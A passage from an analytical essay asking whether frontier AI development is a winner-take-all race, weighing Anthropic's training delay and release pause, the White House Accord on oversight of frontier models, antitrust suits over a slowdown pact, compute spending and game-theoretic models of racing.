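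Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research into more capable ones. The company calls this wait an experiment.

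Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run very substantial, but the AI Futures Project disagrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

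The difference matters a lot to a company trying to win a single prize. In Gan's contest, a year's lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by 2.5. If three companies are level, losing six weeks cuts one company's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31%, while losing two and a half days cuts it to 33.2%. A company that believed in a permanent prize could therefore accept Anthropic's delay with little effect on its chance of winning, provided its researchers kept working.

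The delay costs more for a company selling a product, because a late release loses sales whatever happens in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how OpenRouter buyers respond to capability implies that a model six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been sells about 28% less relative to its rivals. Most businesses switch models more slowly than OpenRouter buyers do, so Anthropic would probably lose less.

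Anthropic's pause in general releases is also roughly what a developer would do if it had decided that the race for AGI mattered more than this year's revenue. Anthropic gives up sales, but its own researchers can still use the unreleased model and competitors can't distill it. Anthropic gives a different reason for the pause, and the danger of misuse is real, so the pause doesn't prove that Anthropic has made that decision. Still, a company that withholds products isn't necessarily leaving the race.

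The 14-day wait has the opposite effect. During the wait, Anthropic can keep selling the model to approved customers but can't use it to build a better one. Lifland gives estimates for such a wait if it applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Amodei recommends that governments require the longer wait.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
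|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Gan's contest, a company that alone fell two to four weeks behind would lose 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points of its chance of winning, roughly six to eleven times what it would lose from Anthropic's training delay. So the waiting period, which got much less attention than the delay, is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to risk losing a race. It is still weak evidence, because Anthropic can drop the experiment at any time.

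Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and already planned to use its chips for the later stages of training. Another replied that someone at the company would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outsiders can't check, but the doubters will have a good case if the next model arrives on the old schedule.

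A third commenter explained why a worried company might slow down a little but refuse to stop. Its leaders might think that AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make things worse, but asking everyone to slow down would still be sensible. This is roughly Amodei's position. It assumes that it matters who builds AI first, but not that the winner gains wealth or power, so a company could race for this reason without wanting either.

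### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
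2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal duties, and none of its terms limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Sacks treated it as an achievement, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start."

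Either kind of company could easily have signed it. One that wanted a permanent prize could accept audits that didn't slow it down, and one that expected to sell AI for decades would want customers to trust the industry. Huang made the commercial case at the signing when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." A limit on the speed of development would have been a better test of which view a company held, because a company confident of winning a permanent prize would resist one unless it thought the danger outweighed the prize.

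OpenAI and Anthropic have both since asked for common limits, which suggests that neither is confident of winning. They may still expect one company to win. A company that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of winning permanently, and a two-in-three chance of losing to someone else, may prefer that nobody wins. A common limit also suits whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

Agreement among the companies also carries a legal risk. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and that many people suspected ulterior motives. Within days, four consumers had sued those companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow AI down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*,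 the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on pace, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

American antitrust law assumes a continuing market, in which slower product development harms customers. But if AI development is a dangerous race, the same slowdown protects them. A court may therefore have to decide which view is right long before anyone reaches AGI.

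### Where the computing power goes

Anthropic's spending seems to fit the view that AI development is a race. In the first half of 2026, it spent the equivalent of about 60% of its revenue on computing for future models, which was about 80% of its total computing spending. Alphabet and Microsoft spend roughly 10% to 17% of their revenue on all research.

Fast growth explains much of the difference. Anthropic's spending on future models averaged $4.85 billion a quarter in the first half of the year, which is 29% of its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. A company whose sales are growing this quickly has to build models for next year's customers, and it can't stop building them if each one loses half its market share within twelve weeks. Both views therefore predict heavy spending on research.

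OpenAI's stated priorities lean further toward the race. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, lists three main goals. The first includes building an automated AI researcher, and the second is delivering the benefits of scientific and economic growth. In his principles, Altman gives another reason for buying so much computing power while revenue is relatively small. He wants to make AI cheap enough for everyone to use. A company's choices during a chip shortage would be better evidence than either text, because it would cut off customers first if it were chasing a permanent prize and researchers first if it feared losing customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about its internal allocation for outsiders to tell what it does when chips run short.

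### Who gains from calling it a race?

People who describe AI development as a race usually do so to support a policy they want. OpenAI argued in written testimony to the US Senate in 2025 that American-led AI had to prevail over authoritarian AI and that the stakes could not be higher. If Congress believes this, it will hesitate to pass rules that slow American companies down, and it may help them get land and electricity for data centers. Amodei uses the contest with China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Huang's idea of an infinite race supports his company's interest in looser controls, because selling chips to a rival is less dangerous if that rival can never win permanently.

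Investors who believe that the winner takes everything can justify an enormous valuation for a company with little profit. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But if investors really expected one permanent winner, they would fund the favorite and not its rivals, so only the leader gains from persuading them that there will be one. The other developers have reason to tell investors that the market has room for several companies, as Altman did when he removed the cap on profits.

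Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, although a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and told his new shareholders that the company had delayed its next product. An ordinary chief executive would avoid announcing such a delay if he could. But calls for caution can also help a company recruit researchers and win over cautious customers, as Amodei says.

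### Can talk of a race create one?

Hanson warned in 2008 that if enough people see a technology as a fight to the finish, it will become one. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives this some support. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split led to a race-like contest to build ever more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

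RAND's two-country model shows how little it can take. With a danger cost of 30, mutual caution and mutual racing were both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. From the payoffs in that model, a country should accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival is accelerating is greater than

1 − (0.5 − x) × (A − B) ÷ c

With x at 0.3, A − B at 80 and c at 30, this threshold is 47%. A government that saw a 40% chance that its rival was racing would hold back, but a few speeches that raised its estimate to 50% would start it racing. The rival would see this and have to follow. Claims about the prize also matter, because if being first rather than second were worth only 40, the government would hold back until it was 73% sure that its rival was racing.

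Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing toward superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top on safety, Anthropic pushes other companies into both races. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that a leader can do more to move other companies toward better practices. He also concedes that a company can do some of this from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

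There are also good replies to the general charge that talk of a race creates one. If AI has the sudden jumps in capability that Yudkowsky expected, talk didn't create them, and a government that refused to mention them would be unprepared. Rivals judge each other by their actions as well as their speeches. China can see American data centers going up, and OpenAI would notice Anthropic taking its customers. Companies in a continuing market would have enough reason to hurry even if their chief executives never used the word "race."

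The charge is strongest against governments, because they have less to observe than companies do. A company can watch its competitors' prices and products, but a government can't see how close a foreign laboratory is to automating its research or what its leaders intend to do afterward, so it has to rely much more on what they say. Lifland thinks this could favor restraint. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China kept racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan depends on China believing the signal, but the US government has been saying since July 2025 that it intends to win.
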